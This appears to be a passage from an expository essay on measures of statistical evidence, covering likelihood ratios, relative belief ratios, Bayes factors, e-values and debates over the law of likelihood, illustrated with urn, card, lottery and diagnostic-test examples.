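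The likelihood ratio has no such ceiling. For the disease test it depends only on the test, but in other cases it can also depend on the priors. In the earlier example with three urns, the probability of a white ball was 1/4, 1/8 or 1/2, depending on the urn. To find how probable a white ball is if it did *not* come from the first urn, we have to average 1/8 and 1/2, weighted by how probable the other two urns were. If they were equally probable, the average is 5/16, and the likelihood ratio for the first urn against its negation is 0.8. If the second urn was far more probable than the third, the ratio is close to 2. So a white ball can count for or against the first urn, depending on the relative priors of the other two.

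In cases like this, the ratio measure fits better with favouring. With equal priors, the white ball multiplies the probability of the first urn by 6/7 and that of the second by 3/7. Dividing 6/7 by 3/7 gives 2, which is the likelihood ratio between the two urns, because P(E) cancels. The likelihood ratios of the two urns against their negations are 4/5 and 1/3, and dividing 4/5 by 1/3 gives 2.4 instead.

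To avoid using priors, Halpern and Pucella divide the likelihood of each hypothesis by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses under consideration, which gives the urns 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Equal priors would give the same numbers as posterior probabilities, but Halpern and Pucella advise against reading them as probabilities. The drawback is that the numbers depend on which hypotheses are considered. Without the third urn, the first would score 2/3.

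### The case for the relative belief ratio

Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto, has argued for years that the ratio measure, which he calls the relative belief ratio, is better than the Bayes factor. In this debate, "Bayes factor" means the posterior odds of a hypothesis divided by its prior odds. This quotient equals the likelihood ratio of the hypothesis against its negation.

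Al-Labadi and colleagues point out that the Bayes factor is the relative belief ratio for H divided by the one for not-H. They think comparing the two makes little sense, because any evidence for H is automatically evidence against not-H. That objection seems weak, because a person deciding between H and not-H needs the odds.

Al-Labadi and colleagues make a better argument about exact values. Suppose the hypothesis is that a drug changes blood pressure by exactly zero. If the prior spreads probability smoothly over all possible effects, every exact value has a probability of zero, so the prior odds are zero too. To get a Bayes factor, statisticians usually put a lump of probability on the exact value first. Al-Labadi and colleagues object to changing a good prior to suit the measure. The relative belief ratio works with the original prior, because one can divide the posterior density at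 zero by the prior density there. They also show that as the data get further from the hypothesis in a standard test of an average, the relative belief ratio with a smooth prior approaches zero, but the Bayes factor with the corresponding common choice of prior never does.

How much this matters depends on the hypothesis. Someone who thinks the drug may well have no effect already puts positive probability on an effect of exactly zero, and Al-Labadi and colleagues accept that such priors are sometimes appropriate. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) restates the preference for the relative belief ratio but still counts the Bayes factor as a valid measure of evidence.

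Al-Labadi and colleagues also deny that the size of either measure shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose the culprit in a crime has a trait that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 share, and a randomly chosen person has it. Both measures are about 100 in favour of guilt. If the population is a million and 1,000 people still have the trait, both measures are about 1,000. Yet the probability that the person is guilty is 1 in 1,000 in both cases. They conclude that the posterior probability should measure strength, because it shows how strongly we should believe what the evidence indicates.

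A defender of the likelihood ratio can accept all these figures. In the larger population, the suspect's prior probability of guilt was ten times lower, so the evidence had to raise it by a factor ten times as large to reach the same posterior. If strength means how much the evidence contributes, the evidence was stronger in that case. A court also needs to know the posterior probability, but that measures how well the evidence and the prior together support the conclusion.

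### How often a high ratio favours the wrong hypothesis

Even a perfectly conducted test sometimes produces strong evidence for a false hypothesis. The likelihood ratio limits how often this can happen. Suppose that H2 is true, and call an outcome misleading if it is at least k times as probable on H1 as on H2. Then for each misleading outcome e:

P(e|H2) ≤ P(e|H1) / k

If we add up both sides over all the misleading outcomes, the left side becomes the probability of getting a misleading outcome when H2 is true. The right side becomes the probability of getting one of those outcomes when H1 is true, divided by k. No probability is greater than 1, so if H2 is true, the chance of a ratio of at least k in favour of H1 is at most 1/k.

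Royall's urns reach this limit. The mixed urn yields three white balls in a row with a probability of 1/8, and the ratio is then 8, so the limit is also 1/8. In the disease test, a healthy patient has a 0.02 chance of a positive result, just below the limit of 1/47.5, or about 0.021.

The chance of strongly misleading evidence is often much smaller than the general limit. Good considers an experiment in which the weight of evidence for the true hypothesis follows a bell curve with an average of 16 decibans, a ratio of 40. The chance of a ratio above 100 in favour of the false hypothesis is then about 1 in 740, compared with a limit of 1 in 100. Weak evidence is far more common, since the weight has about a 1 in 6 chance of falling below 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5 in favour of the true hypothesis.

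The limit holds whatever the priors are, but the share of strong evidence that misleads depends on them. In the earlier count, where one person in a thousand was ill, about 95 per cent of positive results came from healthy people. If one person in five were ill, about 8 per cent would.

The proof also requires us to choose both hypotheses before we see the outcome. It doesn't apply to a hypothesis made to fit the outcome, such as the hidden mechanism that someone proposes after seeing 20 coin tosses.

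A similar limit holds even if the researcher doesn't decide in advance how much evidence to collect. The statistician Herbert Robbins drew attention to this stronger result in 1970, and it follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If H2 is true, and a researcher recalculates the ratio after every observation and is willing to go on for ever, the probability that the ratio *ever* reaches k in favour of H1 is still at most 1/k. The proof is almost the same as before. Each sequence of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches k is at most 1/k times as probable on H2 as on H1. No two of these sequences can both happen, so their probabilities on H1 add up to at most 1, and their probabilities on H2 add up to at most 1/k.

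In the urn example, a researcher who is drawing from the mixed urn and hoping for a ratio of 32 needs five white balls at the start. Once a black ball appears, drawing more balls can't help, because the black ball rules out the all-white urn and the ratio stays at zero.

### E-values

These limits follow from Turing's discovery that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Good illustrates this with a fair die and the false hypothesis that it is loaded to show a six one time in three. A six gives a factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other result gives a factor of 4/5. Since the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. The factor is never negative, so it can't reach k more than one time in k, because those occasions alone would push the average above 1.

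Since about 2020, statisticians have based a separate measure on this property. An e-value against a hypothesis is a nonnegative number calculated from the data whose average, or expectation (hence the "e"), is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis on terms that would not be profitable on average if it were true. If the gambler ends up with 50 dollars, that is evidence against the hypothesis, because the chance of this happening would be at most 1 in 50 if the hypothesis were true.

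A likelihood ratio between two specific hypotheses is an e-value against the one in the denominator. E-values can also measure evidence against composite hypotheses, which cover many specific ones. Suppose the hypothesis is that patients' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 have an average of 0.5, whatever their distribution. Start with 1 and, for each patient, multiply by 0.5 plus the score. If the hypothesis is true and the scores are independent, each multiplier has an average of 1, so the product is an e-value. Ten patients who all scored 0.9 would raise it to about 29. A researcher can also stop at any time, because Ville's guarantee holds for the running product.

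Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with the older measures on 21 properties that various schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence. The table gives their verdicts on seven of these properties. Here, the likelihood ratio compares two specific hypotheses, and the Bayes factor uses priors that express the analyst's own beliefs.

| Property | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | E-value |
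|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can count against a hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits how often it misleads | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| Does not depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
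| Combines studies when early results decide whether later ones take place | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If H2 is specific, a Bayes factor against it is an e-value and has the same guarantee. But when H2 is composite, the Bayes factor has an average of 1 only when we also average over the prior within H2, so it may mislead more often than one time in k if some particular version of H2 is true.

Chugg and colleagues warn against scoring the measures by how many of the listed properties they have, since the properties are not equally important. They conclude that e-values combine attractive features of the other three measures and deserve serious consideration. However, the guarantee makes e-values more conservative than p-values. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 yields a p-value of 0.05, but one standard conversion from p-values to e-values, 1 / (2√p), turns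 a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only about 2.2.

An e-value also does not generally measure favouring. A low e-value need not support the hypothesis, because a gambler who never bets keeps exactly one dollar whatever happens. A high one does not always support a believable rival either. Chugg and colleagues give the example of compressing a string of binary digits with a program such as zip. If the program shortens the string by 20 digits, the e-value against the hypothesis that the digits came from fair coin tosses is about a million. Formally, this is a likelihood ratio between fair tosses and a complicated distribution implicit in the program, but nobody should conclude that this distribution produced the digits.

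In *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, Evans (2024) doubts that e-values measure evidence, because the threshold for rejecting a hypothesis is arbitrary and e-values don't properly express when there is evidence in its favour. The objection about thresholds has little force if researchers just report the e-value, as they can a likelihood ratio. Chugg and colleagues largely accept the other objection, and say that e-values are best regarded as evidence against a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that two analysts can bet differently and get different e-values from the same data. They reply that p-values and Bayes factors leave similar choices to the analyst, but concede that statisticians agree less about what makes a good e-value than about what makes a good p-value.

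## Does an observation always favour the hypothesis that makes it more probable?

The likelihood ratio settles how far an observation moves the odds between two hypotheses. Many philosophers and statisticians hold that it also settles which of the two the observation favours, and how strongly. Their principle is the law of likelihood, which has two parts:

1. E favours H1 over H2 if and only if P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2).
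2. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H1) / P(E|H2), measures the degree to which E favours H1 over H2.

Ian Hacking proposed the law of likelihood in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). A. W. F. Edwards, in *Likelihood* (1972), and Royall, in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), built theories of inference on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists as wanting to say only whether evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only when the comparison rests on objective likelihoods. Deborah Mayo, a sharp critic of the law, concedes in *Tour II Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) that it is intuitively plausible.

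It is easy to confuse the law with the likelihood principle. On that principle, two results are equivalent as evidence if the probabilities that the hypotheses give to one are all the same multiple of the probabilities they give to the other. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, separate the two with an example. A and B are possible results of one experiment, and D is a possible result of another:

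| Result | Probability on H1 | Probability on H2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.423 | 0.039 | 10.8 |
| B | 0.564 | 0.052 | 10.8 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |

B is a third more probable than A on both hypotheses, so A and B are equivalent as evidence by the likelihood principle. The principle does not determine which hypothesis they favour. By the first part of the law, all three results favour H1. By the second part, A and B favour H1 equally, and D favours it slightly more strongly, even though D is the least probable of the three on H1.

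### The case for the law

Two extreme cases make the law attractive. If E could have happened on H1 but not on H2, E refutes H2 but not H1. If E was equally probable on both, it doesn't seem to help us choose between them. The law applies the same principle to the cases in between: an event supports the hypothesis that made it more probable.

A patient from the group in which one person in a thousand has the disease is still probably healthy after a positive test. If evidence favoured whichever hypothesis was more probable once the evidence was in, the positive test would therefore favour health. Royall calls that interpretation of a positive test simply wrong, in a passage that appears in Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog.

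The law also fits some famous scientific arguments. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* cites Sober's view that Darwin used it to argue for common ancestry, and that Eddington used it to argue that the bending of starlight during an eclipse favoured Einstein's theory of relativity. Likelihoodists add that the law provides an objective standard, whereas Bayesian measures of confirmation depend on someone's priors. That advantage is only a matter of degree. *QUOL* points out that researchers sometimes disagree about likelihoods and sometimes agree about priors, as when the priors summarise historical data.

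None of this proves the law. Malcolm Forster and Sober wrote in 2004 that if likelihood is fundamental to the theory of knowledge, we shouldn't expect to justify it by something more fundamental. We can hope at most that it agrees with our judgements about examples and organises them, so the counterexamples are important.

### A spade and an ace

Bayesians usually explain favouring in terms of confirmation: E favours H1 over H2 if and only if it confirms H1 more strongly than it confirms H2. This account is equivalent to the first part of the law on the ratio measure of confirmation, because P(E) cancels when we compare the two hypotheses, but not on the other two main measures, as a 2007 example of Branden Fitelson's illustrates.

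We draw a card from a well-shuffled pack and learn only that it is a spade. Let H1 be the hypothesis that it is the ace of spades, and H2 the hypothesis that it is black.

| | Ace of spades | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/52 | 1/2 |
| Posterior | 1/13 | 1 |
| Probability of a spade if true | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a spade if false | 12/51 | 0 |
| Difference measure | 0.058 | 0.5 |
| Ratio measure | 4 | 2 |
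| Likelihood ratio against the negation | 4.25 | Infinite |

According to the law of likelihood, observing that a card is a spade favours the hypothesis that it is the ace of spades over the hypothesis that it is black by a factor of two. Yet the observation proves that the card is black, and the card is still probably not the ace.

A likelihoodist can reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that exclude each other, and that these don't, since the ace of spades is black. They do if we change H2 to the hypothesis that the card is black but not the ace of spades. Of the 25 such cards, 12 are spades, so the likelihood of H2 is now 0.48 and the spade still favours the ace by a factor of about 2.1. This is much easier to accept. If we already knew that the card was black, the ace would have a probability of 1/26. Learning that the card was also a spade would double that to 1/13 and lower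 the combined probability of the other black cards.

The proviso does not remove the conflict with the difference measure. Learning that the card is a spade raises the probability of "black but not the ace" from 0.48 to 0.92, a far larger increase than the ace's. But the increase is larger only because the broader hypothesis started out 25 times as probable. Its probability less than doubled, while the ace's quadrupled.

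Sober discussed a different card example, which he credited to Stephen Leeds. In one version, we learn that the card is an ace. H1 is that it is the ace of hearts, and H2 is that it is either the ace of spades or the ace of clubs. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive and both have a likelihood of 1, so by the law of likelihood the evidence favours neither. But H1 now has a probability of 1/4 and H2 a probability of 1/2. The difference measure is 0.23 for H1 and 0.46 for H2, and the likelihood ratios against their negations are 17 and 25. On both measures, the observation is better evidence for H2 than for H1.

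Sober's response was to restrict the law to cases in which the probabilities of the hypotheses are not under consideration, perhaps because they are unknown or not well defined. This gives up a lot, because doctors often know how common a disease is, and on a strict reading they could not then use the law to say that a positive result favours disease by 47.5 to 1. A better reply for likelihoodists is to accept the result. H2 was twice as probable as H1 before we learned that the card was an ace, and it still is. Learning this made both hypotheses 13 times as probable, so it gave us no new reason to prefer either.

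### Catch-all likelihoods and the weak law

Fitelson traces the trouble in the spade example to something the law ignores, namely how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is false. The bare negation of a hypothesis is called a catch-all, because it covers every alternative, and P(E|not-H) is therefore a catch-all likelihood. The spade had a probability of about 0.24 if the card was not the ace of spades, but none at all if it was not black. The weak law of likelihood takes both kinds of likelihood into account:

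E favours H1 over H2 if P(E|H1) > P(E|H2) and P(E|not-H1) ≤ P(E|not-H2).

All the Bayesian measures that Fitelson considers satisfy the weak law. For the ratio measure, the first condition is enough. For the likelihood ratio against the negation, H1 has the larger numerator and a denominator that is no larger. The difference measure takes a little algebra. Write m for P(E), a for P(E|H) and b for P(E|not-H). Since m is an average of a and b, weighted by the probabilities of H and not-H, P(H) equals (m − b) / (a − b). It follows that:

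P(H|E) − P(H) = (a − m)(m − b) / [m(a − b)]

If E confirms both hypotheses, a is greater than m and b is less than m. Raising a or lowering b then makes the expression larger, so the hypothesis with the higher likelihood and the lower catch-all likelihood gains more. The cases in which E disconfirms one or both hypotheses work similarly.

Not every possible measure of confirmation satisfies the weak law. In *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, Festa and Cevolani construct one that violates it and obeys an "antilikelihood" condition instead, though they admit that such conditions look strange at first sight.

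The weak law avoids Fitelson's counterexample because it implies nothing about that case. The hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades meets the first condition but not the second, and meeting both is sufficient for favouring but not necessary. The law also implies nothing about "black but not the ace", because the probability of a spade is only 1/27 if that hypothesis is false.

The second condition can make a difference only when the two hypotheses have different priors, as they did by a factor of 26 in the original spade example. The weak law can then fail to give a verdict where the full law gives one. If the priors are equal, the average m is the same for both hypotheses and has the same weights, so the hypothesis with the higher likelihood must have the lower catch-all likelihood. A Bayesian who objects that the law ignores catch-all likelihoods is therefore still objecting, indirectly,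 that it ignores priors.

### The rival that fits perfectly

A harder objection, which Royall himself raised, concerns hypotheses invented to fit the data. Suppose we turn over the top card of a shuffled deck and find the ace of diamonds. The probability of this was 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds, so by the law of likelihood it favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured a trick deck of that card just as strongly. So it seems we will always find strong evidence against a normal deck, even when the deck is normal.

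Royall's answer was that this confuses evidence with belief. We may still think the deck is normal because the trick deck was so improbable beforehand, but the ace can be strong evidence for the trick deck even so. A calculation supports him. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that a conjuror had switched the deck for one with 52 identical cards, and that each card was equally likely to be the one copied. Before the draw, the odds of 52 aces of diamonds against a normal deck were 1 to 5,148. The ace shortens them to 1 to 99, a factor of 52. But it also rules out the other 51 trick decks, so the probability that the conjuror switched the deck is still 1 per cent. The ace favours one particular trick deck over a normal one, but not the hypothesis that the conjuror switched the deck, because the ace of diamonds had a probability of 1/52 whether he did or not.

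The statistician George Barnard put the objection in its most general form in a 1972 review of Hacking's book, which Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes. Hacking had proposed rejecting a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. Barnard replied that there is always such a rival: "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The hidden mechanism set to produce exactly the observed run of 20 coin tosses is a rival of this kind, and it makes that run about a million times more probable than a fair coin does.

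Mayo finds the appeal to prior beliefs inadequate. As Error Statistics explains, two researchers may arrive at the same plausible hypothesis, one by predicting the data and the other by searching the data for a pattern. The prior and the likelihood ratio are the same in both cases, but Mayo thinks only the first researcher has good evidence. Mayo also objects that relying on priors leaves researchers to correct bad evidence with their own opinions, when a theory of evidence ought to protect them from those opinions. Mayo locates the defect in the test, and asks how probable it was that the procedure would find a rival with such a high likelihood ratio even if the original hypothesis were true. In the trick deck example, that probability is 1 in 52 if someone named the deck before the draw and 1 if they named it afterwards.

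The objection is convincing as a criticism of anyone who reports the ratio of 52 without saying how they chose the rival hypothesis. It is less clear that the ratio itself is wrong. Suppose we return the ace, shuffle and draw again. If the deck is normal, the probability of a second ace of diamonds is only 1/52, and this time the trick-deck hypothesis was proposed before the draw. Mayo and Royall should both regard a second ace as strong evidence for the trick deck, though they disagree about whether the first ace was evidence for it at all.

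### Comparing only within a model

Some defenders of the law would exclude Barnard's rival from the comparison. Edwards's definition began with the words "Within the framework of a statistical model", and in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, Lew (2015) argues that critics have overlooked this limit. A statistical model here is a family of hypotheses that differ only in the value of one or more parameters, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. On Lew's account, the law compares only parameter values within one model.

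With 15 heads in 20 tosses, it makes a large difference to consider only hypotheses that give the coin the same chance of heads on every toss. The best-fitting chance is then three in four, which is favoured over a fair coin by only the 13.7 to 1 calculated earlier. The hypothesis that each toss had to land as it did is excluded, along with its ratio of a million, because it does not give every toss the same chance of heads.

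Lew defends the restriction by arguing that statisticians define likelihoods only up to an arbitrary constant, which cancels in the ratio of two likelihoods from the same model but may not cancel when they come from different models. This argument is not wholly persuasive, because if two hypotheses from different models each give the data a definite probability, we can divide one probability by the other without using an arbitrary constant.

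The restriction also does not, by itself, resolve an example that the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1969. An instrument gives a single reading of an unknown quantity. Either it is perfectly accurate, or its readings spread up to 100 units on either side of the true value. Suppose it reads 17. The hypothesis that the instrument is perfect and the true value is 17 gives this reading a probability of 1. No hypothesis on which the instrument is inaccurate gives it a probability above about 0.01. So any reading favours some hypothesis with a perfect instrument over every hypothesis with an inaccurate one, by a factor of at least 100, even if the instrument is in fact inaccurate. The true value and the instrument's accuracy are both parameters of one model, so Lew needs more than the restriction to answer the example.

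Lew answers that Birnbaum asked about the instrument's accuracy but let the true value, which was irrelevant, determine the result. The problem is like drawing from an urn that holds either balls of a single colour or balls of 201 colours, when we don't know which colour to expect. One ball is no evidence either way, because a single draw always shows exactly one colour. Two balls of the same colour would favour the first possibility by at least 100 to 1, and two different colours would refute it. Treated in the same way, a single reading of 17 gives a ratio of 1 between the accurate and the inaccurate instrument. That is clearly the right answer, but to reach it we had to decide which features of the data and the model to ignore.

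Lew accepts that the restriction means the law cannot compare some hypotheses. The lost comparisons may include some of the law's most persuasive examples, since it is hard to see common ancestry and separate ancestry as two values of one parameter. When Lew defended the restriction in the comments on Error Statistics, another reader asked what prevents anyone from expanding the model to include both hypotheses. Lew replied that the larger model must give definite probabilities for all its parameter values, and that one large enough to include the "sure thing" would leave nothing to compare it with. But consider a model in which each of the 20 tosses has its own chance of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Every parameter value gives definite probabilities, and the model includes both the fair coin and Barnard's rival, so the two can be compared and the ratio is a million again.

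Nobody would use that model, because it has as many parameters as tosses. Lew makes a similar complaint about Birnbaum's model, which has two parameters for one reading. So the restriction works only if we first choose a sensible model, and the law doesn't help us choose one.

### Excluding ad hoc hypotheses

Robin Collins, a philosopher of religion, restricts the law in another way. In *The Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), which argues that the fine-tuning of the universe for life is evidence of God, Collins relied on the law without restriction. After criticism from Draper and others, Collins applied it only to hypotheses that are not ad hoc in *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (2008). A hypothesis is not ad hoc if there are motivations for believing it apart from the data in question.

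Collins imagines rolling a die 20 times and getting an unremarkable sequence, with a probability of about one in 3.6 million billion. Someone then proposes that a demon fond of exactly that sequence made the die produce it. Under the unrestricted law, the rolls overwhelmingly favour the demon hypothesis over chance, which Collins finds contrary to common sense. In a second version, days before the rolls, occultists announce in front of reliable witnesses that a demon called Goodal has revealed her favourite number and wants it to come up. If the die then produces that number, Collins thinks the rolls do favour the Goodal hypothesis, though we might still have other reasons to reject it.

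The contrast is convincing, but the law can account for it without the restriction. As with the trick deck, we have to distinguish the hypothesis that a particular demon controls the die from the hypothesis that some demon does. If a demon was equally likely to favour any sequence, the hypothesis that some demon controls the die makes the actual sequence no more probable than chance does. The rolls therefore give no reason to believe in demons, and show only which sequence the demon must favour if there is one. The occultists' announcement changes this because it ties the demon to one sequence before anybody rolls the die.

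An advantage of Collins's restriction is that no one has to assign probabilities to different hypotheses about demons. Its main weakness is vagueness. Collins gives a sufficient condition for not being ad hoc but no necessary one, and "independent motivations" could be strong or very weak. If they are reasons to think the hypothesis has some probability apart from E, then applying the restriction requires a rough judgement of the hypothesis's prior probability, which likelihoodists hoped to avoid. The restriction also does not exclude some of the cases that worry Mayo. If a researcher searches through dozens of well-motivated hypotheses and reports the one that fits best, the restriction does not rule it out, because the hypothesis is not ad hoc.

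Collins discusses a related trick, protecting a hypothesis by adding to it. A defendant's fingerprints on a murder weapon favour guilt over innocence, but not over the hypothesis that the defendant is innocent and somebody with almost identical fingerprints held the weapon, since the match is to be expected on that hypothesis too. Collins says that such a hypothesis has "probabilistic tension", meaning that one part of it is very improbable given the other. Suppose that, if the defendant is innocent, the chance that such a double held the weapon is one in a million. The addition raises the probability of the match from about one in a million to 1, but it makes the prior a million times smaller, so their product, which determines the posterior odds, stays the same. An addition of this kind can always give a hypothesis a high likelihood, and because the law of likelihood compares only likelihoods,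 it takes a judgement about priors to recognise the offsetting drop in the prior.

### What would Bayesians with different priors all accept?

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf approach the law from the opposite direction. They ask which claims about evidence every Bayesian would accept, whatever their prior. If H1 and H2 are specific hypotheses that exclude each other, the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Everyone who gives both hypotheses some probability will shift their odds towards H1 in exactly the cases in which the first part of the law implies that the evidence favours H1, and a higher ratio shifts everyone's odds further. The results A and D from the earlier table, with ratios of 10.8 and 12, illustrate this, if we suppose for the sake of comparison that either H1 or H2 is true:

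| Prior for H1 | After A | After D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf turn this into the robust Bayesian support principle, on which E is at least as good evidence as F for H1 over H2 if, on every prior, E leaves H1 at least as probable as F does, given that one of the two hypotheses is true. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the likelihood ratio for E is at least as high as the one for F, apart from a technical condition about evidence with zero probability. The likelihood principle follows in a similar way, since two results are equivalent by that principle exactly when, on every prior, they lead to the same posterior probabilities.

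This derivation assumes from the start that the hypotheses exclude each other, a condition that seemed ad hoc as a reply to Fitelson. It also shows that when H1 and H2 each cover several specific hypotheses, all Bayesians will agree that E favours H1 only if every version of H1 makes E at least as probable as every version of H2 does. "Some trick deck" fails this test against a normal deck, because most trick decks could not have produced the ace of diamonds. Someone who suspected a conjuror of preferring diamonds would take the ace as evidence of a trick, but someone who suspected a preference for hearts would not.

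The result also bears on why Hacking gave up the law. By 1972 he doubted its second part. Error Statistics reports his example of capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, when the numbers start at 1. If every tank was equally likely to be captured, the likelihood ratio for a total of 2,176 tanks against 3,000 is 3,000 / 2,176, or about 1.4. A measurement with normally distributed errors could favour one length over another by the same ratio, but Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was the same in both cases. The robust Bayesian can say that it is the same in one respect, because both observations multiply anybody's odds by about 1.4. The cases differ in other ways, such as the tank ruling out every total below 2,176, but those differences concern other pairs of hypotheses.

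But the derivation only ranks evidence by strength. The logarithm of the ratio would give the same ranking, so the derivation doesn't show that a ratio of 20 is twice as strong as a ratio of 10. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf then drop numerical probabilities and assume only that people can judge one thing to be more likely than another, subject to some weak rules of coherence. They prove that a version of the first part of the law still holds. The second part does not, because there is no ratio without numbers. They suspect that the second part seems plausible only because it coincides with the robust Bayesian principle when probabilities are numerical.

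This support is awkward for likelihoodists. It gives them most of their law, but only on the grounds that likelihood ratios govern how people with priors should change their minds. It also won't persuade Mayo, because she rejects the verdict that the ace of diamonds favours the trick deck over a normal one, which every Bayesian who gives the trick deck some probability accepts.

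## When does a reason to favour a hypothesis become a reason to believe it?

Someone who fully accepts the law of likelihood still has to decide how to use its results. Royall distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse: what the evidence supports, what to believe given that evidence, and what to do. On his view, a likelihood ratio is enough to answer the first question, but what to believe also depends on the prior odds, and what to do depends on both of these and on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

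For example, when one person in a thousand has the disease, a positive result on Royall's test leaves odds of only about 1 to 21 that the patient is ill. The doctor should believe that the patient is healthy, but whether to treat the patient anyway depends on the treatment. Treating is better on average than doing nothing if:

P(disease) × benefit to a sick patient > P(no disease) × harm to a healthy one

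Here the benefit would have to be more than 21 times the harm. A doctor may therefore be right to treat a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. Tokhadze adds that if the medicine is harmless, the doctor can reasonably prescribe it without knowing the exact prior.

### How probable must the hypothesis have been already?

Suppose the evidence favours H1 over H2 by a factor of k. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the two hypotheses end up equally probable if:

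P(H1) / P(H2) = 1 / k

After the observation, H1 is more probable than H2 if the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds of H1 against H2 is greater than 1. With a likelihood ratio of 32, Royall's benchmark for strong evidence, H1 must have been more than 1/32 as probable as H2 beforehand.

Believing H1 takes more than a reason to favour it over H2. Suppose H1 and H2 are the only possibilities, and we want H1 to reach a probability of 0.95. The posterior odds must then be 19 to 1, so the prior odds must be at least 19 / k, where k is the likelihood ratio. If k is 32, H1 must have had a probability of at least about 0.37 before the evidence came in.

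Himma (2002), in *Prior probabilities and confirmation theory*, criticises an argument for God's existence that moves too quickly from favouring a hypothesis to accepting it. The argument starts from fine-tuning, the fact that life would be impossible if any of various physical laws and properties had been slightly different. It relies on the principle that if an observation is more likely under H1 than under H2, it supports accepting H1 over H2. Himma argues that this use of the principle faces straightforward counterexamples, and that the principle should apply only under certain conditions.

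Suppose ten million people hold one lottery ticket each, and Mrs Lee wins. Her win had a probability of one in ten million if the draw was fair and 1 if the organiser rigged it for her, so it favours rigging by a factor of ten million. But we shouldn't conclude from every win that somebody rigged the lottery. If organisers rig one draw in a thousand, and are equally likely to choose any ticket holder, the odds are still 999 to 1 that Mrs Lee won fairly.

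Now suppose that Mrs Lee is the organiser's sister, and that one in ten rigged draws is rigged for a sister. Then the prior probability that the organiser would rig the draw for her was 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is still ten million, but the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that she didn't win fairly. Himma's target principle is false if "supports accepting" means that we should accept H1. If the phrase means only that the observation counts in favour of H1 over H2, the principle is the law of likelihood, and the lottery does not refute it.

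In Reasonable Faith's *Fine Tuning and the Prior Probability of Theism*, William Lane Craig, who defends the fine-tuning argument, explains that fine-tuning can strongly confirm theism without making it more probable than atheism. Theism becomes more probable than atheism only if the prior probability of God's existence is also not much lower than that of God's non-existence.

### Can likelihoods guide belief without priors?

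Greg Gandenberger argues in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (2015) that even a large likelihood ratio can't justify belief by itself. This matters because scientists seldom know the prior odds between two deep theories. Gandenberger says we want a method of evaluating hypotheses to respect what the data mean as evidence, guide belief or action directly, and avoid inputs that have no basis in evidence. In his view, each of the main schools of statistics fails to do one of these things. Frequentists, who use methods such as significance tests, violate the likelihood principle and so don't respect what the data mean as evidence. Bayesians use prior probabilities that have no basis in evidence. Likelihoodists avoid both faults but give no guidance about what to believe or do.

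Likelihoodists might try to add a rule for belief, which Gandenberger calls a norm of commitment. His paper *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014) offers a proof that no such norm based purely on likelihoods meets even minimal requirements. His later paper, *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016), concludes that there is no good way to use likelihoods to guide beliefs or actions without appealing to priors.

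According to Tokhadze, the 2016 argument depends on "minimal comparative proportionalism", a principle that Gandenberger thinks all likelihoodists should endorse. On this principle, there is some number r, greater than 1, such that a rational person believes A over B, at least to some degree, whenever their total evidence favours A over B by a factor of r or more. The principle seems undemanding, because the threshold could be a billion and, since the principle concerns *total* evidence, no further evidence could outweigh the ratio.

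Tokhadze's example of the problem is a machine that holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9. It either selects tickets at random, giving each a 50 per cent chance, or selects the same set every time. On its first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of this was 1 in 1,024 if the machine works at random and 1 if it was bound to select those four. If the threshold r is 1,024 or less, we should believe that the machine was bound to select them. But any other selection would have favoured some other fixed set just as strongly. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a machine with 40 tickets would produce a ratio of about a trillion.

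This is worse than jumping to a conclusion. If the machine was bound to select 0, 4, 6 and 8, then it follows a fixed rule, so some fixed rule is at least as probable as that particular rule. We would therefore know before switching the machine on that, whatever it selected, we would come to think a fixed rule more probable than random selection. We should then think so already, before seeing any tickets.

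As with the trick deck, a likelihoodist can still say that the first run favours the set 0, 4, 6 and 8 over random selection, because the example refutes only the rule that takes us from favouring to belief.

### Comparing plausibility

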